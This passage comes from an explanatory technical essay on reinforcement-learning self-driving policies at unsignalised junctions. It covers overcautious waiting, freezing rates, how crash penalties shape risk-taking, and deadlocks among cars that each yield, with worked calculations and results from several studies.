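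Drivers therefore ignore an input when using it doesn't increase their reward. A collision penalty can be enough to make them use it if the input helps them avoid collisions, but in Tartu the stop lines apparently didn't help. The drivers had the exact positions and speeds of the vehicles around them, so they could work out who should go first without using the lines. The other cars were copies that also ignored the lines, so the lines were no help in predicting what those cars would do. A driver that began waiting at stop lines would have lost time and gained very little.

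Perfect sensing may be part of the reason. Sisask and colleagues plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to their simulator, because a real car must cope with both. If Pal and colleagues' results carry over, the stop lines should become more useful with these additions, although the drivers could still settle on the wrong car going first.

Gigaflow's drivers make the comparison harder to interpret. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes training them with sensor noise and a restricted view of their surroundings. They had almost no stop-sign violations on the CARLA routes where the Tartu drivers had many, but their network was about ten times larger and they drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training. At the published rate of 42 years of experience per hour, ten days of training is roughly 10,000 years, compared with 57 years for the Tartu model. Sisask and colleagues point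 out that the Gigaflow article is inconsistent about whether stop lines affected the reward. Noise, scale or a stop-line penalty could each explain the difference.

More training alone seems unlikely to produce the legal rule. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained drivers by self-play for up to 100 billion steps. With a simple reward, they almost never caused a collision with copies of themselves. They did worse in traffic that followed a standard car-following formula, and further training did not close the gap. Practice with copies makes drivers better at following whatever convention they share, whether or not it matches the traffic code.

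Capasso's drivers probably used their colours partly because the penalty for hitting a white car was half that for hitting a black one. Even with equal penalties, the colours would be a convenient tie-breaker, because whenever one car in a pair sees the other as black, the other sees it as white. Waiting for black cars and waiting for white cars would both prevent collisions, but the lower penalty for hitting a white car favours waiting for black cars, which is the legal convention.

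The colours were also much easier to use than a stop line because they showed priority directly. A Tartu driver would have to connect a line to a lane, and the lane to another car, before it could use the line as a tie-breaker. Capasso's drivers also practised only at three small junctions, where knowing who goes first is most of the task, while the Tartu drivers had to learn a city with 436 kilometres of lanes, parked vehicles and pedestrians. And because Capasso's signs changed at random, his drivers could not infer priority from the shape of the road.

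The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these reasons matters most. Two experiments that neither team ran would help to separate them. The first is to retrain Capasso's drivers with equal crash penalties. If the drivers still used the colours but sometimes settled on the wrong order, the colours would explain why they could coordinate at all, and the original unequal penalties would explain why they chose the legal order. The second would test the same idea by giving the Tartu drivers a priority flag without changing their reward.

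Human driving data may substitute for a rule reward when a team has no reliable check for yielding. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their drivers 1 point for reaching the goal and deducted 1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also penalised them for departing from a model trained to imitate just 30 minutes of human driving. In tests among recorded human traffic, the share in which the driver caused a collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. In videos, the drivers kept larger distances and yielded more at junctions.

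Cornelisse and colleagues did not measure whether the car without priority was the one that yielded, so their drivers may just have yielded more often regardless of priority. But imitation can make a yield line useful to a driver that can observe it, because people tend to slow down at the line and a policy that ignores it will drive differently from them.

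## Overcautious driving: causes, signs and remedies

A driver that yields to everyone will rarely break the right-of-way rule, but it will hold up the traffic behind it and may never get across a busy road.

Such waiting is overcautious only if the driver could have gone safely. A driver with priority sometimes has good reason to yield, because going would be lawful but not clearly safe. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a car on a main road, next to a cyclist, that lets another car merge ahead of it although the other car should wait. In a second scenario, a less careful driver with right of way doesn't slow down for a car that may turn left across its path, and the two collide.

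### Creeping for a view

Very slow driving can also be sensible. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) simulated a left turn across two lanes, with obstacles 30 to 90 metres long blocking the view. The other cars never braked, so pulling out in front of an unseen one was likely to end in a crash. One learning driver could only wait or go, another could also creep forward before going, and a third could accelerate and brake freely. The team compared them with a hand-written rule that made the car creep forward, then go once every approaching car was enough seconds away.

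With the longest obstacles, the results were as follows. The time-outs are what remains after subtracting successes and crashes from 100%.

| Driver | Success | Crashes | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, wait or go | 26.3% | 27.9% | 45.8% |
| Learned, wait, creep or go | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Learned, free choice of speed | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Hand-written rule with creeping | 87.6% | 0% | 12.4% |

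The wait-or-go driver could not improve its blocked view, so it either went without seeing whether the way was clear or waited at the line until its 60 seconds ran out. Letting the driver creep forward eliminated nearly all of both failures. The driver using the hand-written rule also crept forward, but it often timed out before finding a gap it would accept.

Creeping is useful if it shows the driver something new and the driver then acts on it. A driver that creeps into a junction with an open view gains no new information about the traffic and stays in the conflict area longer. Crossing 10 metres takes 2 seconds at 5 metres per second and 10 seconds at 1 metre per second.

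The hand-written rule was also overcautious where nothing blocked the view. Isele and colleagues set its safety margin to the lowest value that produced no crashes. On a busy six-lane road, the rule crossed within the 20-second limit in only 39.2% of runs, compared with 98.5% for the learned wait-or-go driver, which crashed in 0.8%. The rule waited until every car had cleared its path, whereas the learned driver set off earlier because it could predict that a car in a distant lane would be gone before it reached that lane. In four easier manoeuvres, the learned driver crashed 7 times in 40,000 runs. It was faster than the rule in all four, and other cars braked for about as long in either case. Learned drivers can also become overcautious, although learning looked like a cure for the problem when this research began.

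### How much risk a delay justifies

Suppose a driver loses d points for each second of delay and C points for a crash, and the next safe gap is w seconds away. If it goes now, it will crash with probability p. Leaving discounting aside, going is better on average when

p × C < d × w, or p < d × w / C

Zhang and colleagues deduct 1 point per second and 15 points for a crash at full speed. If the next gap is 6 seconds away, going pays up to a crash risk of 6/15, or 40%. Discounting lowers this limit to about 27%, assuming that the crossing takes five seconds and a crash happens after two. (These figures follow from the published values but don't appear in the article, and the same is true of the other break-even calculations in this section.)

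No one would accept a driver that takes such risks on a real street. Raising the crash penalty to 1,500 points lowers the crash risk above which the driver should wait to 0.4%, but the driver then has to distinguish very small risks. If the true risk of going is 0.2%, going loses 3 points on average and waiting loses 6, so the driver should go. But if its estimate for either action is wrong by just 1% of the crash penalty, the error is 15 points, five times the difference it has to detect.

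The driver's risk estimate improves only slowly with more experience. In 1,000 entries at a risk of 0.2%, the driver will crash twice on average, but about one sample in twenty will contain five or more crashes. In those samples the estimated risk is at least 0.5%, and waiting looks better than entering.

A driver is more likely to correct an underestimate of risk than an overestimate, because its estimate affects what it experiences next. A driver that underestimates the risk of entering a junction keeps entering, crashes, and raises its estimate. If it overestimates the risk, it stops entering except when training makes it try an occasional random action, so it gets little evidence that it was wrong. Bad luck can therefore leave it waiting for a long time.

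The size of a crash penalty is hard to interpret without knowing the penalty for delay. The merging planner in *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) loses 1,000,000 points for a collision. At each step, it also loses 200 points times the square of its distance in metres from the centre of the target lane. At 3.5 metres, that is 2,450 points per step, so the penalty for a crash equals that for about 400 steps in the wrong lane.

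Waiting can also reduce the return noticeably even when the time penalty is tiny. In the collision-based reward that Kamran and colleagues used for comparison, a driver gains 1 point for crossing, loses 2 for a crash and loses 0.00001 per step. With half-second steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a six-second wait reduces the value of a successful crossing by about 11%. Going immediately therefore has a higher expected return than waiting if the crash risk is below about 3.8%, and almost all of the pressure to go comes from the discount factor.

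Zhang and colleagues' crash penalty rises with speed, so a crash loses the driver 7 points at 1 metre per second and 15 at 5. This is reasonable because slower crashes do less harm, but it also favours creeping where creeping makes a crash no less likely. Covering two metres at the lower speed takes 1.6 seconds longer, which loses 1.6 points, but a crash at that speed loses 8 points less. If the crash risk is the same at both speeds, creeping is the better choice once that risk exceeds 20%. In cross traffic, the risk may even be higher for the slower car because it is in the way for longer.

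### Learning to wait before learning to cross

The break-even risk depends on the reward, but the actual risk depends on the driver's skill. Early in training, the driver can't judge gaps, and a large share of its entries may end in a crash. Waiting is then the right choice at its skill level, even though a better driver should enter.

This seems to have happened to Zhang and colleagues' drivers. At first they ignored the rule and still often reached the goal. They then drove conservatively, which reduced collisions but lowered their success rate because many episodes timed out. Later, the driver that earned points for waiting went through a second, longer phase of this kind.

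A driver at this stage has to enter the junction to improve, but it estimates that entering is worse than waiting. A smaller crash penalty would get it moving sooner, so researchers have often kept this penalty low. Knox and colleagues examined what such low penalties imply for a fully trained driver.

### Rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that anyone with a stake in the outcome would prefer the parked car. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could calculate the total reward in both cases, seven gave the higher total to the car that crashes.

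The other two needed a finer test, which adds a third journey that reaches the destination safely. Somewhere between certain success and a certain crash there is a probability of success p at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. This is the indifference point:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for a journey, without discounting. Solving for p gives

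p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

At that point the car completes p / (1 − p) successful journeys for every crash. The crashed journey covers half the route, so the distance per collision is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

Isele and colleagues' reward gives 1 point for a crossing and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 per step. Standing still until the 100-step limit totals −1. A successful crossing of five seconds, or 25 steps, totals 0.75, and a crash halfway through it totals about −10.1. These values put p at about 0.84, or roughly five successful crossings per crash. If the crossing is 30 metres long, a driver that crashed every 170 metres would be as good as one that never moved. (This is an illustration of the formula and not Knox and colleagues' own estimate.)

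Knox and colleagues compared their results for the nine rewards with accident figures for American drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimated for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds and still be acceptable.

They consider the objection that a realistic collision penalty would stop the car from moving at all. They accept that this can happen, since a learner may correctly find that it isn't yet safe enough to drive and then get stuck, but they blame the training method. The reward defines the task, so it shouldn't be made more lenient because the learner is still bad at it. A designer could start with a driver that already has some skill, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driver improves.

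This argument seems only partly right to me for junctions, because a 0.2% risk is still hard to tell from a 0.4% one after the early crashes are over.

Increasing the penalty gradually helps a driver through early training, when it performs badly, but the driver still ends up with the full penalty and the same rough estimates.

A reward can therefore be far too lenient and still produce a driver that won't move. Under Zhang and colleagues' reward values, going is worth a crash risk of more than a quarter in the example above, yet their drivers went through a phase of frequent time-outs. A driver freezes when it expects a bad outcome from going at its current level of skill, even if the reward would allow the best possible driver to take large risks. Lowering the crash penalty to cure the freezing makes the reward even more lenient.

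### What the driver can't tell

Some drivers wait because of what their training taught them to expect from others. Zhang and colleagues say that some earlier work assumed the learner always has the lowest priority, and they warn that this can cause overcaution and deadlock. They cite as an example Isele and colleagues, who don't state this assumption but whose set-up comes close to it. The learner always starts from a standstill and has to cross or join a stream of traffic. In the tests with a blocked view, the other cars could not slow down for it, so it could not learn there that another car might be obliged to wait.

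*Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (2019) provides evidence that this kind of experience affects how a learner drives. Its reward has no right-of-way term, but whether the simulated cars give way to the learner depends on which road has priority. When the learner trained on the priority road, it came to expect others to give way and drove more aggressively. A driver trained only on the side road would presumably be too cautious and wait even when other cars were giving way to it.

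Even a driver that knows who has priority can't be sure that others will respect it. In *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (2021), the learner turns right into a stream of traffic at a T-junction. If it pulls out, conservative drivers yield, but aggressive ones carry on and hit it. Suppose 30% of the drivers are aggressive and the learner can't tell which. If its reward gives a break-even risk of 40%, this lack of knowledge makes it reckless, because it should pull out in front of anyone. If the break-even risk is 0.4%, the learner becomes overcautious, because it should wait for everyone, although 70% of them would have let it in.

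Better information about other drivers' intentions helps in both cases. The merging planner with the million-point penalty uses a classifier, trained on real traffic, to estimate how likely another car is to yield. The attention-based driver in the 2019 study picks up cues about intentions by itself. In one recorded scene, it starts accelerating as soon as another car's change of direction shows that the car is turning right and will not cross the attention-based driver's path.

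A limited view can have the same effect as uncertain intentions if the driver always assumes the worst. Kamran and colleagues compared their learned drivers with a hand-written rule that let the car go only if it would be safe even with another car hidden just beyond the visible stretch of road, driving at the speed limit. When they reduced the sensor range to 40 metres, the rule never let the car go. For example, a hidden car 40 metres away at 36 km/h would arrive in four seconds, and the rule required a three-second margin, leaving one second to get across. The learned driver completed the same tests because its reward let it weigh a small risk against progress.

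### The freezing rate

Researchers usually detect overcaution by counting episodes in which the driver neither arrives nor crashes. Cao and Yun (2022), in *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving*, call this the freezing rate:

freezing rate = 100% − collision rate − success rate

The drivers had 13 seconds for each of two tests, a left turn at a junction where the crossing road had priority and a two-lane roundabout. One used an ordinary deep Q-network. Another added an attention mechanism, which lets the network give more weight to the vehicles that matter most.

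| Driver and place | Collisions | Success | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, junction | 56.9% | 29.2% | 13.9% |
| With attention, junction | 14.6% | 52.6% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary, roundabout | 14.7% | 34.0% | 51.3% |
| With attention, roundabout | 12.8% | 83.9% | 3.3% |

Adding attention seems to have remedied the overcaution at the roundabout. The freezing rate fell by 48 percentage points, and collisions fell slightly. In a recorded episode, the driver without attention waited even when it seemed safe to enter, and moved only when the roundabout was completely empty and its time was nearly up.

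The freezing rate at the junction more than doubled, but this doesn't mean that the driver got worse. Two other drivers in the study, trained with different algorithms, never froze there but crashed in about 65% of episodes. Cao and Yun also noticed that other cars sometimes crashed into each other and blocked the road. The ordinary driver ran into the wreck, which counted as a collision, while the driver with attention stopped behind it until the time-out, which counted as freezing. Cao and Yun don't report how many of the frozen episodes happened this way.

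The 13-second time limit could also cause a driver that correctly gave way to count as frozen. The driver started 60 metres before the junction and had to travel at least 25 metres beyond its turning point. At 36 km/h, those 85 metres take 8.5 seconds, which leaves 4.5 seconds for giving way. Waiting for two or three cars on the priority road could take longer than that.

The measure also misses overcaution in successful episodes. A driver that rejects three good gaps and takes the fourth gets the same score as one that takes the first, as long as both arrive within the limit. The score also doesn't distinguish a car waiting behind the line from one that has stopped in the middle of the junction, or a needless wait from a deadlock. A rule monitor could measure overcaution more directly by adding up the time a driver waits at the line while no vehicle with priority is near and nothing blocks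 its path. Average crossing time, which Isele and colleagues report alongside success and crashes, also reflects some of this hesitation.

### Rewarding caution only where there is risk

The dense, risk-aware rewards described earlier could also reduce overcaution, because a driver that can distinguish dangerous entries from safe ones has less incentive to avoid all of them.

Kamran and colleagues' risk-aware driver chose to stop only about an eighth as often as the hand-written rule, but drove slowly about as often. The driver trained on collisions alone also stopped rarely, but it drove slowly only about a ninth as often as the rule. The risk-aware driver had therefore kept the slow approach and dropped most of the stopping. It also did better in four conditions harder than its training:

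| Test condition | Collision-based reward | Risk-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 60% success | 80% success |
| Severely blocked view | 60% | 100% |
| Noisy speed measurements | 50% | 90% |
| Sensor range of 40 metres | 90% | 100% |

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues found that their own risk term raised success from 64.0% to 73.1% in the lightest traffic and from 36.3% to 48.4% in the densest. Time-outs fell to zero, from 0.3% in the lightest traffic and 1.0% in the densest. Average speed rose slightly in light traffic and fell slightly in dense traffic. The driver became safer without becoming hesitant, but it had almost never timed out before, so the experiment doesn't test whether a risk term would get a frozen driver moving. The team gave progress a high weight to prevent freezing, and they warn that with the lowest weight, the driver may learn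 to stay where it is forever.

### Penalising needless stops

A more direct remedy is to deduct points when the driver stops without a reason. Li and Czarnecki's ranked driver, for example, receives a small penalty for failing to proceed. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) prints the code for another such penalty. Its standard driver loses 10 points for stopping when it has right of way or can safely enter, and gains 30 for stopping when it can't safely enter. If it has right of way but someone else is entering anyway, both terms apply and stopping still earns 20 points, so the driver has no reason to insist on its priority. An "impatient" version loses 10 points for any stop.

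Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, use a much larger penalty. Their driver loses 10 points for stopping without reason, the same as for running a red light or failing to yield at a pedestrian crossing. It gains 2 points for a correct stop and loses 50 for a collision. In 25 test episodes with different amounts of traffic, it had no collisions and averaged about 4.5 metres per second. But the team didn't train a driver without the penalty for needless stops, so the effect of that penalty is unknown. The test route also had only traffic lights and pedestrian crossings.

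Making the two penalties equal could be dangerous if the driver's observations are uncertain. Driving at the speed limit earns this driver up to 3 points per step, even when it should have stopped. Suppose it estimates a probability q that a pedestrian is about to cross. Stopping is worth 2q − 10(1 − q) and driving on is worth 3 − 10q, so stopping is better only when q exceeds about 59%, unless the driver also expects a collision. This did no harm in the simulation because the driver received the exact state of the lights and the distance to any pedestrian crossing the street. A car that relies on cameras would need a smaller penalty for stopping needlessly than for failing to stop.

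The condition for the penalty is also hard to get right. Braoui and colleagues at first penalised the driver if it failed to brake within a fixed distance of a red light or a crossing. It stopped too early when the distance was long, and learned to break the rule without being penalised when it was short. They solved this by placing an invisible car of zero length at the stop line whenever the driver had to stop, so that the driver could approach the line as it would the back of a queue. At an unsignalised junction, someone would first have to decide which gaps in traffic are large enough to enter, since that determines whether a stop was needless.

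### Raising penalties slowly and asking for advice

Knox and colleagues proposed increasing the collision penalty gradually but didn't test it. *CORAL* similarly adds its traffic-light terms only after the driver has learned to move. The method suits drivers that freeze because their early entries end in crashes. It would help drivers less if their estimates are too rough for the final penalty.

Expert advice could break the same cycle by showing the learner successful crossings that it wouldn't yet attempt. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) tested this at unsignalized junctions in CARLA. The expert was CARLA's traffic program, which has access to the exact state of every vehicle. During training, the learner followed the expert for up to five steps when its own estimates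 disagreed with one another or when its preferred action had an unusually wide range of bad outcomes. It then had to drive without advice for the next five steps.

When expert advice was available for half of the training steps, the success rate in tests without the expert rose from 67% to 74% in fairly dense traffic and from 55% to 61% in the densest. When advice was available for three quarters of the steps, the rate fell to 64% and 47%, lower than with no advice. Advice for a single step at a time made little difference, probably because the learner never saw a whole manoeuvre.

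It is unclear how much of the improvement came from less overcaution, because the study's failure rate combines collisions, leaving the road and time-outs. Abouelazm and colleagues also made the trained driver brake to a stop whenever its uncertainty was unusually high, and its success rate in the fairly dense traffic rose again, to 76%. This suggests that freezing wasn't the driver's main problem, since a driver that already waited too much would hardly have benefited from stopping more.

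## Deadlock at junctions without signals

An overcautious driver waits when it could safely go. In a deadlock, no driver moves, though each may be right to wait given what it can expect of the others. Judging gaps better wouldn't help, because all the cars are standing still.

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of deadlock between two self-driving cars. One is going straight through a junction and the other is about to turn left across its path. The first car detects the turn and stops to let the second through, but the second has also stopped to let the first go by.

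They define deadlock with a wait-for graph. Each car is a point, and an arrow runs from car A to car B if A is waiting for B to move. In the example, the two cars are waiting for each other, so their arrows form a closed loop. Any closed loop is a deadlock, however many cars it contains.

A group of cars that are all waiting for one another must contain a loop. Because the group is finite, a trail from any car to the one it is waiting for, and so on, eventually returns to a car already passed. If there is no loop, the trail ends at a car that isn't waiting for any of the others. That car can leave, then the one waiting for it, and so on until the junction is empty. A queue behind a broken-down car is therefore not a deadlock, because the trail ends at the broken-down car, which is waiting for a tow truck and not for another car in the queue.

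*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) applies computer science's four conditions for deadlock to a junction. Only one vehicle can use a space at a time, each vehicle keeps the space it holds while waiting for more, no vehicle can be forced to give up its space, and the vehicles wait for one another in a circle. Removing any one of these conditions prevents deadlock, but the first has to stay because it prevents collisions. Designers can therefore make a vehicle give up space or keep the circle from forming.

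A car at the stop line can yield by waiting, but a car inside the junction may have to move out of the space it occupies. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes four vehicles stuck in the middle, each occupying the space that another needs next. Driving more boldly cannot free them, so one has to reverse. *A-DRIVE* (2022), a recovery method for cars that communicate by radio, determines which one. Cars inside the junction take priority over cars outside, because a car has to leave the junction to clear it. If the cars blocking each other are all inside, the one that would have the most difficulty reversing goes first.

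### Four cars under priority to the right

The rule itself can create the loop. Suppose cars arrive at the unsigned German crossroads from all four directions at once, all going straight on. The car from the south must wait for the car from the east, which must wait for the car from the north. The car from the north must wait for the car from the west, which must wait for the car from the south. All four drivers are obeying the law, and none of them may go. If any one car were missing, the other three would have a clear order.

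Official guidance mostly describes meetings of fewer than four vehicles. The California DMV handbook has drivers who arrive together yield to the right, which produces the same loop at an all-way stop. Pennsylvania's *Online Driver's Manual* states its rule for two vehicles and adds that two drivers facing each other can both proceed with caution. This doesn't break the loop, because facing cars that go straight aren't waiting for each other. Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* applies the right-hand rule to "two or more vehicles", which works for three but is circular for four. It also tells drivers to roll slowly forward after stopping to show that they intend to go.

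The German code comes closer to an answer because it requires drivers to give up priority when the situation demands it, once they have reached an understanding. If the driver from the east waves the northbound car through, that car no longer has to yield, and the others can follow without further waving. The northbound car goes first, then the car from the west, the car from the north and finally the car from the east.

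One driver waving another through doesn't always end the deadlock. If the northbound car wants to turn left, it also has to yield to the oncoming car from the north. In Austria, which has the same right-hand rule (JUSLINE's *§ 19 StVO 1960*), a driver who waives priority doesn't affect anyone else's priority, according to a court headnote, JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1972/5/30 8Ob101/72* (1972). The northbound car would therefore still be waiting for the car from the north, which is waiting for the car from the west, which is waiting for the northbound car. This leaves a loop of three cars instead of four, and a second driver has to waive priority to break it.

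A learning driver may never encounter such deadlocks in training. *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* left out junctions where every arm has the same sign. This removed every loop that the right-hand rule can produce among cars going straight on at a four-way junction, because one arm with a different sign makes some car go first or last. A simulator can also keep the deadlock from appearing. When four cars reached their stop signs together in a test reported in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), the simulator ignored the right-hand rule and sent them off in the order the program had created them. Traffic kept moving, but no driver could have worked out that order by observing the road.

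If a learner does meet the four-car loop, its reward may tell it to stay there. Under Zhang and colleagues' payment for waiting, a driver in the loop always has a vehicle with priority to wait for, so it does best by collecting points until the time-out. Their one-off penalty does better here. Standing still until the time-out totals about −10, while crossing at once and accepting the penalty totals −8.95, so the driver should go. (These figures extend the earlier worked example and don't appear in the article.)

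A rule that leaves every driver waiting needs an exception, and human drivers use an informal one. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) observes that in real deadlocks one or more drivers usually test whether they can go first, which helps everyone agree on an order. The paper's simulation copies this by adding exploratory movements when every car in the conflict has stopped and none decides to move.

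Ordering cars by arrival avoids most loops, because two cars can't each have arrived before the other. *Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams* (2022) numbers vehicles in the order they enter the junction area, and they move up by one whenever a vehicle receives the right of way. Vehicles usually can't swap places, because that could easily create a loop of waiting vehicles. However, one faulty vehicle at the front blocks every later vehicle whose path crosses its own. The paper also calls this a deadlock, although it is a queue by the definition above.

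### Two cars that each yield

The second cause is the design assumption that the learning car always has the lowest priority. This simplification seems safe, and with a single learner it mostly leads to long waits rather than deadlock. The other cars don't wait for the learner, so no cycle of waiting forms and the learner eventually gets its turn.

When two overcautious reinforcement-learning cars meet at a junction without signals, each waits for the other. Neither has misjudged a gap, and either would have got through if the other had been an ordinary driver. The deadlock needs at least two cars trained this way, so tests with only one among scripted cars can't reveal it. It would first appear when a company had enough of these cars on the road for them to meet regularly.

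Better priority information prevents deadlock only if the cars agree on it. *A low-cost Framework for Decentralized Autonomous Intersection Management* (2023) describes vehicles that wait endlessly because they have reached different solutions, each giving the other right of way. A priority flag could have the same effect if two cars had different maps, or if each mistakenly placed the other on the main road.

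The framework resolves deadlock by having every vehicle at the junction work out the same groups of vehicles that can cross together and pick the same group to go first. A late arrival can lead to disagreement, because some vehicles may include it in their calculation and others may not. A buffer zone before the junction therefore keeps vehicles from driving in immediately after a decision. The method only works if every vehicle runs the same procedure, which human drivers won't.

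### Two identical drivers

Two copies of one policy can deadlock even with no rule and no mistaken assumption. If both receive the same observation from their own side of the junction and always choose the action with the highest value, they will choose the same action, so either both go or both wait.

Game theorists know this situation as the game of chicken, and *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists it as a standard way to model unsignalized junctions. Here is a version with invented numbers, except that the 15 points match Zhang and colleagues' penalty for a crash at full speed. Each entry is what the driver loses:

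| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | 15 | 0 |
| Driver waits | 2 | 3 |

If a driver is certain whether the other car will go or wait, it should do the opposite. This gives two stable arrangements, each with one car going and the other waiting, but two identical drivers have no basis for deciding which of them should go.

They can still choose at random. Suppose the other car goes with probability p. Going then loses 15p on average, and waiting loses 2p + 3(1 − p), which is 3 − p. A driver is willing to mix the two only if they are equally good:

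15p = 3 − p, so p = 3/16

The game is in its symmetric equilibrium when both drivers go with this probability, because neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Both wait in (13/16)² = 66% of rounds, both go and crash in (3/16)² = 3.5%, and exactly one goes in the remaining 30.5%.

At the equilibrium, each driver loses 2.81 points on average, nearly as much as if both always waited. If one driver always went and the other always gave way, even the one giving way would lose only 2 points.

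A driver can be right to wait in a deadlock. Waiting is the better choice whenever the driver thinks the chance that the other car will go is above 3 in 16, or about 19%. Two drivers that each put that chance at 30% will both wait, and both will have chosen correctly given what they knew.

The penalty for a crash largely determines how often this happens. If both going loses C points instead of 15, the same calculation gives p = 3/(C + 1):

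| Loss if both go | Each goes | Both wait | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 15 | 18.75% | 66% | 3.5% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.0004% |

The last row uses the stricter crash penalty from the discussion of overcaution. It nearly eliminates crashes, but almost every round ends in a standstill. The top row suggests why rolling forward works for people. At walking pace, two drivers who start together can both brake, so the loss from both going is small and each can risk going.

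Repeating the game turns a permanent standstill into a delay. If each driver goes with probability 3/16 in every round until at least one goes, they need about three rounds on average, and the chance that both are still waiting after ten is 1.6%. But each extra round also adds a chance of a crash, and about one meeting in ten now ends in one. These figures only illustrate the risk, because drivers who know there will be another round should adjust their probabilities.

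Memory helps break a deadlock if the two drivers remember something different. A car can wait if it has seen the other edge forward, or go if it knows it arrived first. But if both cars stopped at the same moment and haven't moved since, their memories are identical and give them no reason to act differently.

Cars running the same policy need some difference between them to break a deadlock, and randomness can provide it if each car draws its own random numbers. Cars whose random number generators start from the same seed would still move together. Developers can also remove the randomness by accident. A policy that chose actions partly at random in training may have broken ties without anyone noticing, and may lose that ability if the finished version always takes its highest-rated action.

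A **tie-break rule** determines which car goes first without relying on chance. Bozga and Sifakis's fixed ranking of the entries is one example, and cars that communicate could let the lower serial number go first. One car then loses nothing and the other loses 2 points, an average of 1 each, with no crashes or standstills. Both cars have to know the rule and apply it to facts they can both see. Priority to the right is also a tie-break rule, and it works for two cars on neighbouring arms. It fails when there is a car on each of four arms, because every car has to yield to the one on its right and none can go first.

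### What learned drivers have managed

*Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (Killing, Villaflor and Dolan, 2021) studies a conflict that no traffic rule resolves. Two simulated cars approach each other on a residential street with parked cars on both sides. Only one can pass at a time, but there are occasional gaps to pull into. The two cars have equal right of way and can't communicate. Each can keep going at up to 8 metres per second, pull over to the right, or stop, and it chooses again at slightly random intervals of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

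The drivers also differ in how much they care about each other. Once the cars are less than 80 metres apart, each step earns a driver

((1 − c) × own speed + c × other car's speed) / 10

where c is its cooperativeness, between 0 and 0.5. At 0, only its own progress counts. At 0.5, it doesn't matter to the driver which of them moves. A driver knows its own value but not the other's. It gains 8 points for getting through and loses 3 for a time-out, and a collision loses it its speed in metres per second, or 3 points if that is more.

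This formula rewards a driver for the other car's progress rather than for waiting, so the driver has no reason to prolong a standstill. With the published values, a driver with a cooperativeness of 0.5 receives 0.4 points per step if it pulls over while the other car passes at 8 metres per second, and nothing if both stand still.

The cars trained by self-play. During training, the network that estimated values could see both cars' cooperativeness and current commands, while the network that drove had only its own car's information. Killing and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary deep Q-network and two hand-written rules:

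| Driver | Success |
|---|---|
| Rule: pull over once the other car is within 90 metres | 89.10% |
| Rule: work out how far each car can get | 96.40% |
| Deep Q-network | 97.30% |
| New method, against a copy of itself | 99.09% |
| New method, against a separately trained policy | 99.05% |

The hand-written rules failed mostly when the street looked almost the same from both ends, so that both cars had the same options. The learned drivers could resolve these meetings even when both cars ran the same policy with the same cooperativeness. Killing and colleagues think the drivers picked up small details of each other's movements. The irregular timing of decisions and any randomness in the policy may also have helped. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

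The last row matters most for real traffic because it covers policies from separate training runs. These are less likely than copies of one policy to share a private convention, yet they did just as well. They had still learned from the same reward in the same street, so the result is weaker evidence about encounters with people. The success rate also doesn't show how many of the failures were crashes and how many were standstills.

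Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) tested negotiation on narrow lanes in the real world as well as in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, they used reinforcement learning to change how far ahead a conventional planner predicts, and with it the car's driving style, as the other driver's intentions changed. They report that their method did better than the common alternative in both settings.

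Newer methods for robots break the symmetry directly. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) measures the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. When the angle is near zero, the encounter is almost perfectly symmetric, and the robots change speed by as little as possible to break the tie. In *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025) train a network to set how robots should pass each other. For each encounter, it sets a target winding number, which measures how far and in which direction two robots turn around each other. It also learns which encounters matter most. In simulation and with real robots, this method avoided deadlocks and collisions better than the methods it was compared with, especially in crowded and symmetric scenes. Cars at a junction can't choose on which side to pass and have to settle who goes first, so a small change of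 speed is probably more useful for them.

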